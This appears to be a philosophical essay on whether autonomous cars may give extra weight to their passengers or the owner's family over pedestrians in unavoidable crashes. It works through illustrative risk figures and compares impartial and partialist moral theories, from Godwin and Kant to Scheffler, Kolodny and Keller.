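# Should an autonomous system favour its own passengers or family over strangers?

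## The crash dilemma and who decides it

The people responsible for a self-driving car's software have to decide in advance how the car will behave when it cannot keep everyone safe, including whether anyone's safety counts for more. Impartiality means giving equal interests equal weight, no matter whose they are, while partiality means giving some people's interests extra weight because of their relation to the one who acts or for whom the action is done. Parents are partial to their children every day, and few people object. Whether a machine acting for a parent or a paying passenger may be partial in the same way is a newer question. According to Nyholm's *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018), philosophy journals published their first papers on such crashes in 2014, a few years after law reviews did.

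Suppose that a car with one passenger cannot stop in time. If it continues straight, it has a 0.45 chance of killing each pedestrian in its path. If it steers into a barrier, it has a 0.30 chance of killing the passenger. These numbers are invented for illustration. This is the standard case, and it has one pedestrian in the road unless the text gives another number.

The usual way to compare the two options is by expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. If a death counts as 1 and injuries are left aside, the expected harm is 0.45 for the pedestrian and 0.30 for the passenger, so an impartial design steers into the barrier. A design with passenger priority gives more weight to the safety of people in the vehicle by multiplying their expected harm by a passenger weight, *w*, that is greater than 1. An impartial design has *w* = 1. In this crash the passenger's weighted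 harm is 0.30*w*, which exceeds 0.45 when *w* is above 1.5. With *n* pedestrians in the road, the threshold is 1.5*n*. A car with *w* = 2 therefore drives at one pedestrian but steers into the barrier to spare two. A car with *w* = 1.2 has passenger priority but still steers into the barrier in this crash, as an impartial car would.

Family priority differs from passenger priority because it gives extra weight to named people connected to the owner or user, wherever they are. Three variants of the standard case show the difference. In the first, the owner has lent or hired out the car, and the passenger is a stranger to them. In the second, the passenger is the owner's child. In the third, the child is the pedestrian and a stranger is in the car. In the table, each favoured person's risk counts double, and the pedestrian's figure comes first.

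| Variant | Impartial | Passenger priority | Family priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger is a stranger to the owner | 0.45 v. 0.30: barrier | 0.45 v. 0.60: straight on | 0.45 v. 0.30: barrier |
| Owner's child is the passenger | 0.45 v. 0.30: barrier | 0.45 v. 0.60: straight on | 0.45 v. 0.60: straight on |
| Owner's child is the pedestrian | 0.45 v. 0.30: barrier | 0.45 v. 0.60: straight on | 0.90 v. 0.30: barrier |

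Passenger priority and family priority agree when the owner's child is in the car but conflict when the child is in the road, where passenger priority sends the car towards the child. In that second case, family priority and impartiality both favour the barrier, but only because the pedestrian's risk (0.45) is higher than the passenger's (0.30). If the two risks were swapped, an impartial car would go straight on, while a car with family priority would still take the barrier.

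Favouring passengers is different from favouring family, because anyone can be a passenger for the length of a trip, while being someone's child is a personal tie. The two are easy to confuse because the people in a privately owned car are often the owner and the owner's family. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars should "save the one in the car". Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports this as a policy of always prioritising owners, but saving the person in the car does not protect an owner who has lent it to someone else. Von Hugo retracted the statement after an outcry.

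### Who decides

The car decides in a limited sense, since its software computes the manoeuvre in the last second. But the car has no child of its own to protect, so any justification for partiality must come from a person or body behind the software, and those who might provide one do not all have the same reasons.

Philosophers call a reason agent-neutral if it is a reason for anyone. For example, if a manoeuvre would save a child's life, whoever is at the controls has a reason to make it. An agent-relative reason refers back to the particular person who has it. A mother has a further reason to save the child because the child is her own, and a passer-by does not share that reason. Agent-relative reasons can ground a permission to favour oneself or one's own (an agent-relative permission). They can also ground a special obligation, which is a duty owed to particular people because of a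 relationship, a role or a promise.

An owner whose child is in the crash has personal reasons of this kind, but a manufacturer does not. It may, however, have a special obligation to protect the people who ride in its cars, a possibility Keeling mentions briefly in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). Such a duty would support passenger priority, but not family priority, unless the company had sold that as a feature and so promised it. Manufacturers also have commercial reasons that ethicists would not endorse. Damages in American tort law depend partly on the income that a victim's dependants lose. Himmelreich points out in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that this gives a company trying to limit its liability an incentive to make its cars drive more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones.

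The individual programmer is less likely to be the one who decides than the phrase "programmed to kill" suggests. Himmelreich contrasts top-down design, in which engineers write principles that steer the car directly, with bottom-up design, in which a neural network learns to drive from examples. A bottom-up car may have no line of code that ranks passengers against pedestrians. Any such ranking comes from the training data and the objective, and the engineers may find it hard to identify afterwards.

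That leaves the owner and the regulator, and opinions differ sharply, as Nyholm's 2018 survey shows. Nyholm cites Jason Millar's view that a person's car should be a "proxy" for their ethical outlook, which would let owners choose their own settings. He also cites Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues, who propose an "ethical knob" that the car's user could turn. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller want one setting for everybody, on grounds of self-interest. Patrick Lin thinks individual choice is a terrible idea because some people would choose on racist grounds. Nyholm himself suggests a compromise in which the range is fixed for everyone but an owner might, within it, be more altruistic than the rules demand. The proposal is attractive, but it shows only why an owner might lower *w* and leaves open whether she may raise it.

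Himmelreich argues that individuals should not decide privately whom to save. Because people disagree deeply about the question, he says, a society needs a political settlement that its members can accept. A regulator acting for that society is accountable to both passengers and pedestrians, and has no family of its own at risk in the crash.

### A rule in advance

A human driver in the standard crash dilemma has perhaps a second to react, so no sensible person would treat whether she swerves as her considered view on the worth of strangers. Handing control of an autonomous car back to a person in an emergency is often useless, as Nyholm notes, because human reactions are too slow. Somebody therefore has to decide the car's response long before the crash, and that decision can't be excused as a split-second reaction.

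The same response also applies to many crashes. As Himmelreich wrote in The Conversation in 2018, "Algorithms become policy." In a thousand repetitions of the standard case, cars that always go straight on kill about 450 pedestrians, and cars that always take the barrier kill about 300 passengers. A weight of *w* = 2 might seem a mild, forgivable preference in one frightened driver, but it causes about 150 extra deaths per thousand such crashes.

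Whoever writes the rule judges ex ante, before anyone knows who will be in which position. Judged this way, giving extra weight to passengers moves risk from people riding to people walking. Many people do both in the same week, though people who never ride only lose by it. Extra weight for family cannot be defended in quite the same way, because the people it protects are known from the start and a stranger will never become one of them, though she might have a car that favours her own family.

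### Doing harm and allowing it

Expected harm doesn't account for how a death comes about, which most people think matters. On the common view, a surgeon who kills one patient to transplant the organs into five others does wrong. Yet the driver of a runaway trolley heading for five workmen may turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Philippa Foot, who devised both cases, explained the contrast by distinguishing negative duties (not to kill) from positive duties (to give aid). The driver will kill someone whichever way he steers, so he may kill the fewer. The surgeon must choose between killing one person and letting five die, and Foot held that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to give aid.

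Keeling applies the distinction to traffic. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist slides into the crowd and kills them, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but sparing the crowd. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, and that the best explanation is that braking merely allows the deaths.

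The distinction is less useful in the standard case. The car will strike the pedestrian if it goes straight on and carry the passenger into the barrier if it swerves, so it looks like Foot's driver, who kills either way. The software chose the speed and the lane, so it seems strained to defend going straight on by comparing the software to a bystander who declines to interfere with a motion already under way. What a bystander may do is also unsettled. Hölzer (2025) recalls in *Enter Technico* that Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a bystander may divert a trolley from five people to one, then abandoned that view decades later.

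### Are such cases worth discussing?

Many engineers and philosophers regard the crash dilemma as a distraction. Their most common complaint is that such crashes will hardly ever happen. Himmelreich, though a critic of trolley cases, rejects that argument because rare events become certain over enough driving, and the car will do something when one occurs. His own objection is better. A dilemma requires an unavoidable collision and a vehicle that can still choose where the harm falls, and these conditions are hard to meet together. If the car's systems have failed, it probably cannot choose. If they work and the car is moving slowly, it can choose, but a passenger who hits a wall will probably live while a pedestrian who is struck might not, so the harms are unequal. If the car is going fast enough to kill the passenger, it may have no room left to steer. Rebecca Davnall, in *Solving the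 Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), goes further and argues from vehicle dynamics that the best emergency stop is the optimal response in every real case of this type. Hölzer would also make braking the default.

The standard case does not avoid these objections, because it stipulates that the barrier is reachable and that braking will not be enough. It does account for the unequal harms by giving the passenger the smaller chance of death. The threshold of 1.5 then separates the question of how much harm there is from the question of who suffers it.

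Keeling defends trolley cases by arguing that a case can be instructive without ever occurring. There are no ideal gases, but the ideal gas law is still informative about real ones. Trolley cases, on his account, isolate the properties that make an act right or wrong, and those properties also appear in messier situations. He concedes that trolley cases fail as instructions for the car's software, because they presuppose knowledge the car will not have and a style of programming engineers seldom use. He still defends their use in working out what matters, before engineers and others turn the answer into a design.

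Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids raised different objections in 2016, which Nyholm restates in his survey. Trolley cases reduce a situation to a few features, set aside moral and legal responsibility, and assume that the outcome of each option is certain, whereas anyone programming a car has to reason about risk. Keeling answers the last objection with the standard model of decision under risk. For each possible state of the world ωᵢ, from ω₁ to ωₙ, *cr*(ωᵢ) is the car's degree of belief in that state, and *u*(xᵢ) is the moral value of the outcome an act would produce in it. The car should choose the act with the greatest sum of *cr*(ωᵢ) × *u*(xᵢ). The model represents uncertainty through *cr*. Trolley cases bear on *u*, and a programmer needs a view about *u* whether or not the outcome is certain.

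This answer works well for partiality, because a passenger weight belongs to *u* and changes how bad a death counts as being, but not how likely it is. The model suits absolute prohibitions much less well. If killing a pedestrian had infinitely negative value, no trip would be permissible, since every trip carries some chance of it. Himmelreich is right to doubt that principles found under certainty apply to decisions under risk without further argument. For example, Lawlor (2021) argues in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that cars should not swerve where this imposes risk on others, even if one ought to divert the original trolley.

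The objection about responsibility stands, and Keeling accepts that trolley cases cannot supply the whole answer. They omit, for example, whether the pedestrian stepped out against a red light. He concedes less on politics. He says broad public acceptance may be necessary for a rule but is not sufficient, because a public can agree on something immoral. Paulo (2023), in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, has since defended direct analogies between the classic cases and some crashes, against what he takes to be the prevalent view. Nyholm now recommends using the comparison as one method among several, which seems about right.

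Much of this dispute matters less than it appears to, because safety trade-offs between passengers and other people also arise when no crash is imminent. At a pedestrian crossing with a poor view, slowing to walking pace protects anyone who might step out but lengthens every trip for the passengers. Himmelreich observes that above that pace, no car can be sure of stopping for a child who runs into the road at the last moment. Choosing how much room to leave a cyclist when passing involves a similar trade-off. Cars make such choices constantly, and each one shifts a small risk.

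A car that minimises the danger to itself does not necessarily minimise it for others. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a motion planner (the software that picks the car's path) that can minimise risk from any road user's position, and finds that the risk from the car's position generally differs from the risk others face. Those others are often the people with the least protection. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) notes that pedestrians and cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of severe injuries and deaths in collisions. Hölzer adds that a fall in the total number of crashes could hide a shift of danger from occupants to people outside the car.

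A car can therefore give its passengers a weight above 1 without anyone having decided that it should, if its planner counts only the danger to the car. Family priority could hardly arise by accident. The software can favour passengers with no information about them except that they are aboard, but to favour the owner's child in the road it would have to recognise the child. According to Hölzer, present systems cannot reliably tell a pedestrian's age or even always count how many people are there.

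## What impartial and partial moral theories say about the same crash

In *Political Justice* (first published in 1793), William Godwin imagined a fire at the palace of François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, in which a rescuer can save either Fénelon or his servant. Godwin chose Fénelon, who had just conceived *Telemachus*, because the book would make thousands of readers better and happier, and each of them would go on to do good to others. He thought the choice should be the same even if the servant belonged to the rescuer's family. In the first edition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes, the servant is a chambermaid who might be the rescuer's wife or mother. In a later edition, the servant is a valet who might be his brother or father. "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'," Godwin asked, that could overturn an impartial judgement? He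 added that the valet ought to choose to die so that Fénelon might live.

A car with *w* = 1 follows Godwin in ignoring whose wife or father anyone is, but unlike him it also ignores how useful people are to the world, which he thought decisive. One can accept his impartiality about relatives without ranking archbishops above servants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a Kantian would probably doubt whether a rescuer who lets the chambermaid die for the sake of Fénelon's readers is treating her as an equal.

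Godwin denied that I owe my father special treatment for raising me. He argued that a benefactor deserves esteem for having helped a human being, and the fact that I was the one he helped adds nothing. Knowing my friends' merits better than a stranger's may excuse a mistaken preference for them, he wrote, but it doesn't make the preference correct. His one concession was that a man may ordinarily provide for his wife and children before strangers, because society distributes help so haphazardly that everyone needs somebody to rely on. But he held that urgent cases would override this. A crash is an urgent case, so a parent who followed Godwin could feed her own child first, but could not tell her car to protect the child if doing so would harm a stranger more.

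Godwin later listed the book's unqualified condemnation of private affections among its errors (Thomas 2019, *William Godwin*). In *Review of Thoughts Occasioned by the Perusal of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*, Sydney Smith welcomed Godwin's admission that general utility should not be the immediate motive of our actions. But one can give up utility as a motive and still use it as the standard for judging what people do, and much of the later impartial tradition depends on that difference.

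### Impartial theories and the barrier

Act utilitarians hold that the right act is the available one that produces the greatest total well-being, with everyone's counted equally. They would have the car hit the barrier in the standard case and in all three variants, even when the owner's child is the passenger. The parent's grief counts, but the pedestrian presumably has a family too, and without information about either family, the car has to treat the two losses as equal. Act utilitarians also think it makes no difference who does the killing, so they would accelerate into Keeling's motorcyclist to spare the crowd on the pavement.

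Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it conforms to the rules whose general adoption would do the most good. Brad Hooker, who defends the theory, thinks such rules leave considerable room for partiality. A rule requiring parents to look after their own children is an easy example, because parents usually know what their children need and are close at hand. In a crash those advantages disappear, since the car is about equally close to everyone it might kill.

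Another rule consequentialist argument for passenger priority does not depend on relationships. Suppose people refuse to buy impartial cars and keep driving more dangerous ones themselves. If a passenger-favouring rule persuaded enough of them to switch, it might prevent more deaths elsewhere than the 150 or so that a weight of *w* = 2 adds per thousand dilemma crashes. The partial rule would then be better by impartial standards. This argument relies on an uncertain prediction about what buyers would do and how many deaths that would prevent. It also supports passenger priority only while buyers insist on it, and would support family priority equally well if they insisted on that.

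Kantian ethics gives a less definite answer. Immanuel Kant held that a person may act on a principle only if she can will, without contradiction, that everyone act on it. "Cars shall favour their passengers" seems to pass, because a world full of such cars would be worse for pedestrians but not contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a sincere racist could meet a bare demand for consistency. One can strengthen the test by asking whether the car's owner would still endorse the principle if she were the pedestrian. Passenger priority then looks doubtful, but so does nearly every other principle, because someone in a different position would not endorse it.

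Kant also required people to treat humanity as an end in itself and never merely as a means. That would forbid a car from hitting a cyclist to slow itself down, because it would be using the cyclist as a brake. In the standard case the car uses nobody, because the passenger would be at least as safe if the pedestrian were not there. The formula therefore rules out neither manoeuvre. But it rests on the idea that all rational agents have equal dignity, and anyone who accepts that idea needs a special reason to set *w* above 1.

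John Taurek drew a more surprising conclusion from equal respect. He argued that the good of separate people does not add up to a total, so a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five others should toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance of rescue. A car that followed this advice would choose at random, with equal odds. In the standard case, the passenger would have a 0.15 chance of death and the pedestrian 0.225. With five pedestrians, the expected number of deaths would be about 1.28, compared with 0.30 for a car that always took the barrier. Most people will think equal chances do not justify that many more expected deaths. Taurek's car would still be impartial in a legitimate sense, but it would not have *w* = 1 as defined here, because it would not compare sums of expected harm.

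### What nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualists think of moral rules as the terms of an agreement among the people who will live under them. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any system of rules "which no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. His contractors know who they are, but they are not simply out for themselves, because they want an agreement that others can accept too.

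Suppose someone proposes passenger priority with *w* = 2. The pedestrian can object that this rule exposes her to a 0.45 chance of death to spare somebody else a 0.30 chance. Under the impartial rule, the passenger can object that he is exposed to a 0.30 chance to spare somebody else a 0.45 chance. The pedestrian's objection is stronger, so passenger priority seems reasonable to reject. If the parties negotiate ex ante, her objection is weaker for anyone who will also ride, but a person who never rides can still object just as strongly.

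Contractualists usually compare objections one person at a time, which can lead them to protect a passenger when utilitarians would not. If the risks are swapped, so that hitting the barrier has a 0.45 chance of killing the passenger and driving on has a 0.30 chance of killing each of two pedestrians, the expected number of deaths is 0.45 at the barrier and 0.60 on the road. A utilitarian car therefore hits the barrier. But the passenger has a stronger objection than either pedestrian, because the passenger's individual risk is higher. A contractualist who refuses to add up objections would have the car drive on, without giving the passenger any extra weight.

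John Rawls secured impartiality differently, by having people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in society. He meant this for the general principles of social justice, not the whole of morality, but it extends naturally to traffic. The economist John Harsanyi's version is easy to apply there because he asked what a person would choose if she were equally likely to occupy each position. Someone equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian has a 0.15 chance of dying if the car steers into the barrier and a 0.225 chance if it goes straight on, so she chooses *w* = 1 out of self-interest.

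Kantians and contractualists generally let people favour themselves, their friends and their projects, on the ground that a rule allowing everyone to do so is itself impartially acceptable. They reserve strict impartiality for particular roles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives serving on a jury, grading papers and designing legislation as examples. Writing the crash rule for every car on the road looks a lot like designing legislation, while choosing a setting for one's own car looks less like it, so whether these theories require strict impartiality in a crash depends largely on who decides.

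### Partial conduct for impartial reasons

Peter Railton argued in 1984 that even an act consequentialist has reason not to think like one most of the time. His "sophisticated" consequentialist wants her life to do as much good as possible, but she notices that people who calculate before every kindness make poor friends and parents. So she cultivates ordinary affection and rarely consults the theory. She would try to change her character if that would make things go better overall, but she acts, and mostly thinks, much like anyone else. Frank Jackson makes the related argument that a person does the most good by concentrating on a small group whose needs she understands.

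Such a woman might be driving an ordinary car when she sees her own child in the road. She would swerve at once, without comparing risks, and the stranger beside her might die in a crash that she would have avoided if she had calculated impartially. A Railtonian can say that she acted wrongly but from a disposition it was right for her to have, since a mother who could pause to calculate would probably have loved her child less well for years.

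It is hard to see how this argument carries over to software. The reason for accepting a few bad swerves was that nobody can remove them from a loving parent without damaging the love. A car has no affection to damage, so its designers can make it impartial in crashes and leave its owner as devoted as before. Railton's point still applies to the buyer's feelings. A parent may recoil from paying for a machine that would steer her child into a wall, and that reaction may come from the very disposition that makes her a good parent. This is a reason to expect buyers to resist impartial cars, but not obviously a reason to give in to that resistance.

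A further limit, which Benjamin Lange observes in *The Ethics of Partiality*, is that this kind of defence does not give anyone permission to favour their own. It supports partial behaviour only when the impartial good requires it.

### Permissions and duties to favour one's own

Bernard Williams objected to the starting point of such defences. He considered a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man reasons that she is his wife and that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many", because the fact that she is his wife should be enough. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, Williams held that merely considering sacrificing her for impersonal justice would be a moral error.

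This remark is powerful when applied to a husband, but it is harder to apply to cars. It is about what someone should think when a person they love is among those in danger. An engineer who chooses a crash rule years earlier is not in that situation, and would be negligent not to deliberate carefully. Even an owner who opens a settings menu and gives her family a weight of 5 has stopped to consider how much their safety should count.

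Samuel Scheffler's proposal in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) fits the design problem better. He accepted that some outcomes are impartially better than others but denied that a person must always bring about the best one. In his view, people have a prerogative, or permission, to give their own interests more weight than they have from the impartial standpoint. In Lange's example, you might be permitted to give yourself one unit of happiness, or an old friend two, when you could have given a stranger five. Shelly Kagan denies that anyone can justify such permissions.

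A prerogative is optional, so an owner travelling alone may decline to use it and set *w* at 1 or lower, an altruistic choice that Nyholm's compromise would allow. If her child is the passenger, she may not be free to do this, because parents are generally thought to have a duty to protect their children, not just a permission, and she can hardly waive her child's claim to extra protection. If a stranger has hired the car and is riding in it, the owner's prerogative doesn't apply, since neither she nor anyone she cares about is in danger.

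Lange describes three ways in which a special obligation is stronger than what we owe to people in general. We must make greater sacrifices to fulfil it. For example, a mother may have to risk her life to save her own child from a river, but not someone else's. It often takes precedence when we cannot help everyone, sometimes even if a stranger's need is more urgent. It may also weigh more heavily against other duties, including the duty not to harm, a possibility that matters a good deal for cars.

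According to a review of Diane Jeske's 2008 book *Rationality and Moral Theory* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jeske thinks that intimate relationships are a basic source of moral reasons, but only if people enter them voluntarily, so birth alone creates no such reasons. On that view, a car that gives priority to its owner's family should not choose whom to favour by kinship. It might favour a close friend but not a brother whom the owner has not spoken to for twenty years. Jeske (2024), in *The scope and limits of partiality*, adds that our reasons to care for intimates don't by themselves justify our actual habits of favouring them, because we have equally basic reasons to care for anyone in need. Those reasons also apply to the pedestrian in front of the car.

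Care ethicists such as Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings start from relationships of dependence and attention to particular people, and they distrust rules that ignore who those people are. A parent's care for the child on the back seat is a central case for them. But a frightened child in the road is also a particular, dependent person, even if the car detected her only half a second ago. Care ethics gives good reasons to slow down near a school, but it doesn't provide a value for *w*.

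Chinese philosophers argued over the same question more than two thousand years ago. Mozi and his followers taught impartial care for everyone. Confucians replied that love should be strongest towards one's parents and weaken with distance, and Mencius accused the Mohists of denying their own fathers. One of Mozi's arguments applies well to cars. He said that a man leaving on a dangerous journey would entrust his family to someone who cares impartially, even if he scoffs at impartial care himself. A pedestrian, whose safety depends on other people's cars, is in much the same position. The Confucian can answer that what I hope for from others does not settle what I owe my father. But graded love still includes some love for strangers. Mencius thought that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would be alarmed, no matter whose child it was. Such a view could support giving modest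 extra weight to family, but it offers little support for favouring a passenger the owner has never met.

### How much weight is too much

A defender of partiality needs to say how much weight, *w*, the car should give its passenger's life relative to a pedestrian's. Let *q* be the passenger's chance of dying at the barrier and *p* each pedestrian's chance of dying if the car goes straight on, with *n* pedestrians in the road. The car protects its passenger only if *wq* > *np*, or equivalently *w* > *np*/*q*. With the standard risks, this threshold is 1.5*n*.

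If the passenger's harm is given a weight of *w* = 5, roughly the weight implied by letting someone keep one unit of happiness when a stranger could have had five, it comes to 1.50. The car therefore drives at three pedestrians, whose combined expected harm is 1.35, but hits the barrier to avoid four, whose combined expected harm is 1.80. With three in the road, the partial car's choice results in 1.35 expected deaths, compared with 0.30 for the impartial car. In the friend's case, two units against five imply a weight of about 2.5, which protects a passenger against one pedestrian but not two.

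If going straight on is certain to kill a pedestrian, *p* is 1, and under the formula a car with *w* = 5 will still do so whenever its passenger's risk of death at the barrier exceeds one in five. Few people who find a weight of 5 reasonable for happiness will find it reasonable here. Lange meant his figures only to illustrate a permission to do less good than one could, and they give no reason to use the same weights for running people over.

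With *m* passengers who all face the same risk, the threshold falls to 1.5*n*/*m*. If an impartial car (*w* = 1) carries four people, hitting the barrier has an expected harm of 1.20, compared with 0.90 for hitting two pedestrians, so the car goes straight on. That choice minimises expected harm, so this crash alone does not show that the car favours its passengers. Evidence of partiality would come from crashes where the car protects its passengers even though hitting the barrier would cause less expected harm.

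### Forgoing a rescue and doing harm

Nearly all the examples that make partiality attractive are about rescue. If a father swims to his own daughter while two strangers drown, most people would forgive him, and many would think he did his duty. This doesn't show that he may hold a stranger under water and climb on him to reach her, because permission not to save people isn't permission to kill them. If my life simply counted five times as much as yours, I would be allowed to kill you for your lifejacket, so anyone who defends partiality by giving some people's interests extra weight has to explain why that weight doesn't also justify killing.

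A defender of partiality can distinguish harming from withholding aid by restricting the prerogative to cases of withholding aid. Alternatively, she can let special ties affect the duty not to harm, but only to a limited degree. Lange reports a view of this kind, on which we may sometimes harm a stranger to provide something our child badly needs, even though the same harm would be wrong if done for another stranger. Special ties can also protect relatives from harm. If hurting a stranger slightly would spare a second stranger something far worse, we may be allowed to do it, yet it could still be wrong to hurt our own sister or child for the same purpose.

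A mother whose child is in the car could defend going straight on in two ways. She could claim that she may let the car hit the pedestrian for her child's sake, or that she may refuse to have her child driven into a wall for a stranger's sake. Both describe the same manoeuvre, though the second sounds much better. The duty not to harm applies on each side, and the pedestrian's parents could refuse on her behalf in the same words. The child's risk of 0.30 is also the smaller harm. A view that lets special ties loosen the duty not to harm "sometimes", for something badly needed, might still permit the mother's choice when the two risks are close together. On that view, a weight of 5 would be much harder to justify.

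Family priority is harder to defend than it first appears when the owner's child is in the road. If the two risks are swapped so that family priority and impartiality disagree, a car that follows family priority exposes its passenger to a 0.45 chance of death to save the owner's child from a 0.30 chance. The passenger may be a customer who trusted the car to take him home. The owner is then doing the greater harm, to a person in her care, for her child's sake.

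Compare a case of rescue alone. A self-driving car is the only vehicle near a remote accident that it did nothing to cause, and it has room to take one injured person to hospital. One is the owner's son and the other is a stranger who is somewhat worse off. If the owner sends the car for her son, she fails to help the stranger but does not injure him, and the prerogative applies in its original form. Family priority is much easier to defend in ambulance work than in crashes. (Whether a machine may exercise the owner's prerogative without her instruction is a further difficulty.)

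### What justifies partiality, and whom it covers

Philosophers who defend partiality disagree about what justifies it. They mostly have friends and families in mind, and their accounts give different answers when the person to be protected is a paying passenger or the car's owner.

Williams appealed to what he called ground projects, commitments so much a part of who a person is that without them she would have no reason to go on living, let alone to be moral. The account covers an owner riding in her own car, because she can't pursue any project if she is dead. It also covers her child if raising the child is one of those commitments, as it usually is. A stranger who pays for a ride isn't anyone's ground project, and although his own projects give him a reason to want protection, the pedestrian has the same reason. The account has a weakness even in the case of family, because a father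 who loses interest in his daughter still owes her his care, whereas someone who has devoted years to playing the drums may stop without wronging anybody. Sarah Stroud has replied that a relationship can be a joint project, which neither party may drop at will.

Niko Kolodny argues that relationships justify partiality. A relationship between parent and child, or between friends, is valuable for its own sake, and that value creates special obligations to the other person. This account handles the case of the bored father well. It fairly clearly excludes the paying passenger, because both sides value the arrangement for what it delivers, and it ends when he gets out. It also doesn't obviously apply to an owner protecting herself, since she has no relationship of the relevant kind with herself. Critics object that a mother pulling her son out of the water is thinking about him, not about their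 relationship. Kolodny replies that valuing a relationship can consist in focusing on the person.

In *Partiality* (2013), Simon Keller argues that the reason to protect one's child is the child's own value. The relationship is a background condition that enables that value to make a special demand on the parent. A friend and a stranger can therefore be equally valuable, even though their value demands different things of different people. This is appealing for a car because it lets a parent favour her child without pretending that the child in the road is worth less. The passenger's case remains open, because the stranger in the taxi and the stranger on the crossing have the same value. Whether the car may favour its passenger depends on whether a paid ride is an enabling condition, and Keller's own examples are friends, spouses, parents and children. Errol Lord objects that the account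 seems to explain priority for intimates by denying that strangers have a claim on us. A pedestrian has a claim not to be run over whether or not she has met the car's owner. Stone, in a review also titled *Partiality*, concludes that Keller poses an interesting problem but fails to solve it.

All three accounts cover a child, wherever the child is, and none covers a stranger just because he is aboard. The case for passenger priority must therefore rest on more ordinary duties. Lange lists those that philosophers usually cite when they reduce special duties to general ones, including the duty to keep promises and contracts and the duty to aid people we have made vulnerable. A taxi company has a contract with its passenger, and it has made him vulnerable by strapping him into a seat with no steering wheel. But it has also made the pedestrian vulnerable by sending a heavy vehicle down her street,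 and she did not receive a ride in return. Nor does a promise to one person normally cancel what the promiser already owes to others, so a promise to get a passenger to the airport by six does not give the company a right to hit pedestrians on the way.

### Too demanding, or too lucky

The standard objection to impartial ethics is that it is too demanding. An act utilitarian must not feed her own children if the food would do more good elsewhere. It nearly always would, so critics say that following the theory would take over her whole life. Some defenders accept that morality is this demanding. David Brink suggests that apparent worries about a moral theory may be worries about morality itself, which is only one source of reasons to act. Others follow John Stuart Mill and argue, like Railton, that an impartial life needn't look very different from an ordinary one.

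Accepting an impartial car is far less demanding than living an impartial life. If a dilemma like the standard case arose once in ten million trips (an invented figure), always taking the barrier would expose a passenger to a risk of three in a hundred million per trip. That is a small risk to accept for a policy that also protects the passenger whenever he gets out and walks. James Griffin's version of the complaint that impartiality is too demanding is also weaker here. He argued that morality cannot require acts beyond the motivation of a normal human being, and deliberately steering one's child into a wall is surely such an act. With an automated car nobody has to do that, because the parent only has to let the child ride.

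Williams and Michael Stocker feared that impartial theories alienate people from those they love by making them see a wife or a friend as one unit of value among many. But parents who put their children on school buses don't expect the driver to prefer one child to the rest or to run down a pedestrian to save those on board, and they don't seem to love their children less for it. The fear has more substance if a car's owner has to choose the setting. A parent who must personally select "no extra protection for my daughter" is made to express something about her daughter, and that may be a reason to have one rule that no owner selects.

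Partiality faces the opposite complaint, that it rewards luck. Lange illustrates this complaint, which philosophers call the distributive objection, with three people. A and B become close and acquire duties to each other, which leaves C worse off. A and B now do each other the favours they might once have done for C, C loses out whenever they cannot help everyone, and their new duties sometimes override what they already owed C. Yet A and B were already more fortunate than C, because they had the friendship.

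Family priority would reproduce this on the street. If a girl's parents, grandparents and uncle all own such cars, about five vehicles in her town would risk a stranger to spare her. A girl whose relatives all take the bus has no such protection and is one of the strangers those cars would put at risk. The usual reply to the objection is that A and B owe each other more without owing C any less. That is true of many kinds of partiality. If a company fits better airbags for its passengers, or a father spends his evenings teaching his son to cross the road, nobody else is in more danger. The reply fails in the crash dilemma because someone will be harmed either way, so giving the girl extra protection puts somebody else at greater risk. A milder form of the objection applies to passenger priority, and people who can't afford to ride have the most reason to raise it.

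A last difficulty is who may count as one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that much injustice has consisted of treating members of one group impartially and everyone else badly. A philosopher who allows extra weight for a daughter has to explain why an owner may not give extra weight to people of her own race. Accounts based on relationships offer a reasonable first answer, since sharing an ethnic background with millions of people is not a relationship with any of them in the way that raising a child is. Cousins, neighbours and fellow citizens are harder to place. Somebody who programs a car with a list of people to protect has to settle such questions, which a parent at the water's edge never has to do.

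## Whether a person's right to favour themselves or family can pass to a machine

A parent may save her own child first, at least when nobody else is in much greater need. The car carrying the child has no children or friends, and some people who work on machine ethics see this as an advantage. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, write in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* that people are often poor moral decision makers, partly because emotion carries them away and partly because they favour themselves and "those near and dear". They think a well-trained machine could be impartial and still take everyone's feelings into account.

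The Andersons treat partiality as a weakness, which Scheffler, Kolodny and Keller all deny. But the Andersons' own method leaves more room for special ties than their remark suggests. The small humanoid robot they programmed to remind patients to take their medicine balances several prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. One of their examples is the duty to keep promises, which people owe only to those they promised. A robot of this kind could give its owner some priority if ethicists agreed that it should. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons would not let machines decide. That is sensible advice for a robot that can call a nurse, but a car that cannot stop will hit something even when ethicists disagree about what it should do.

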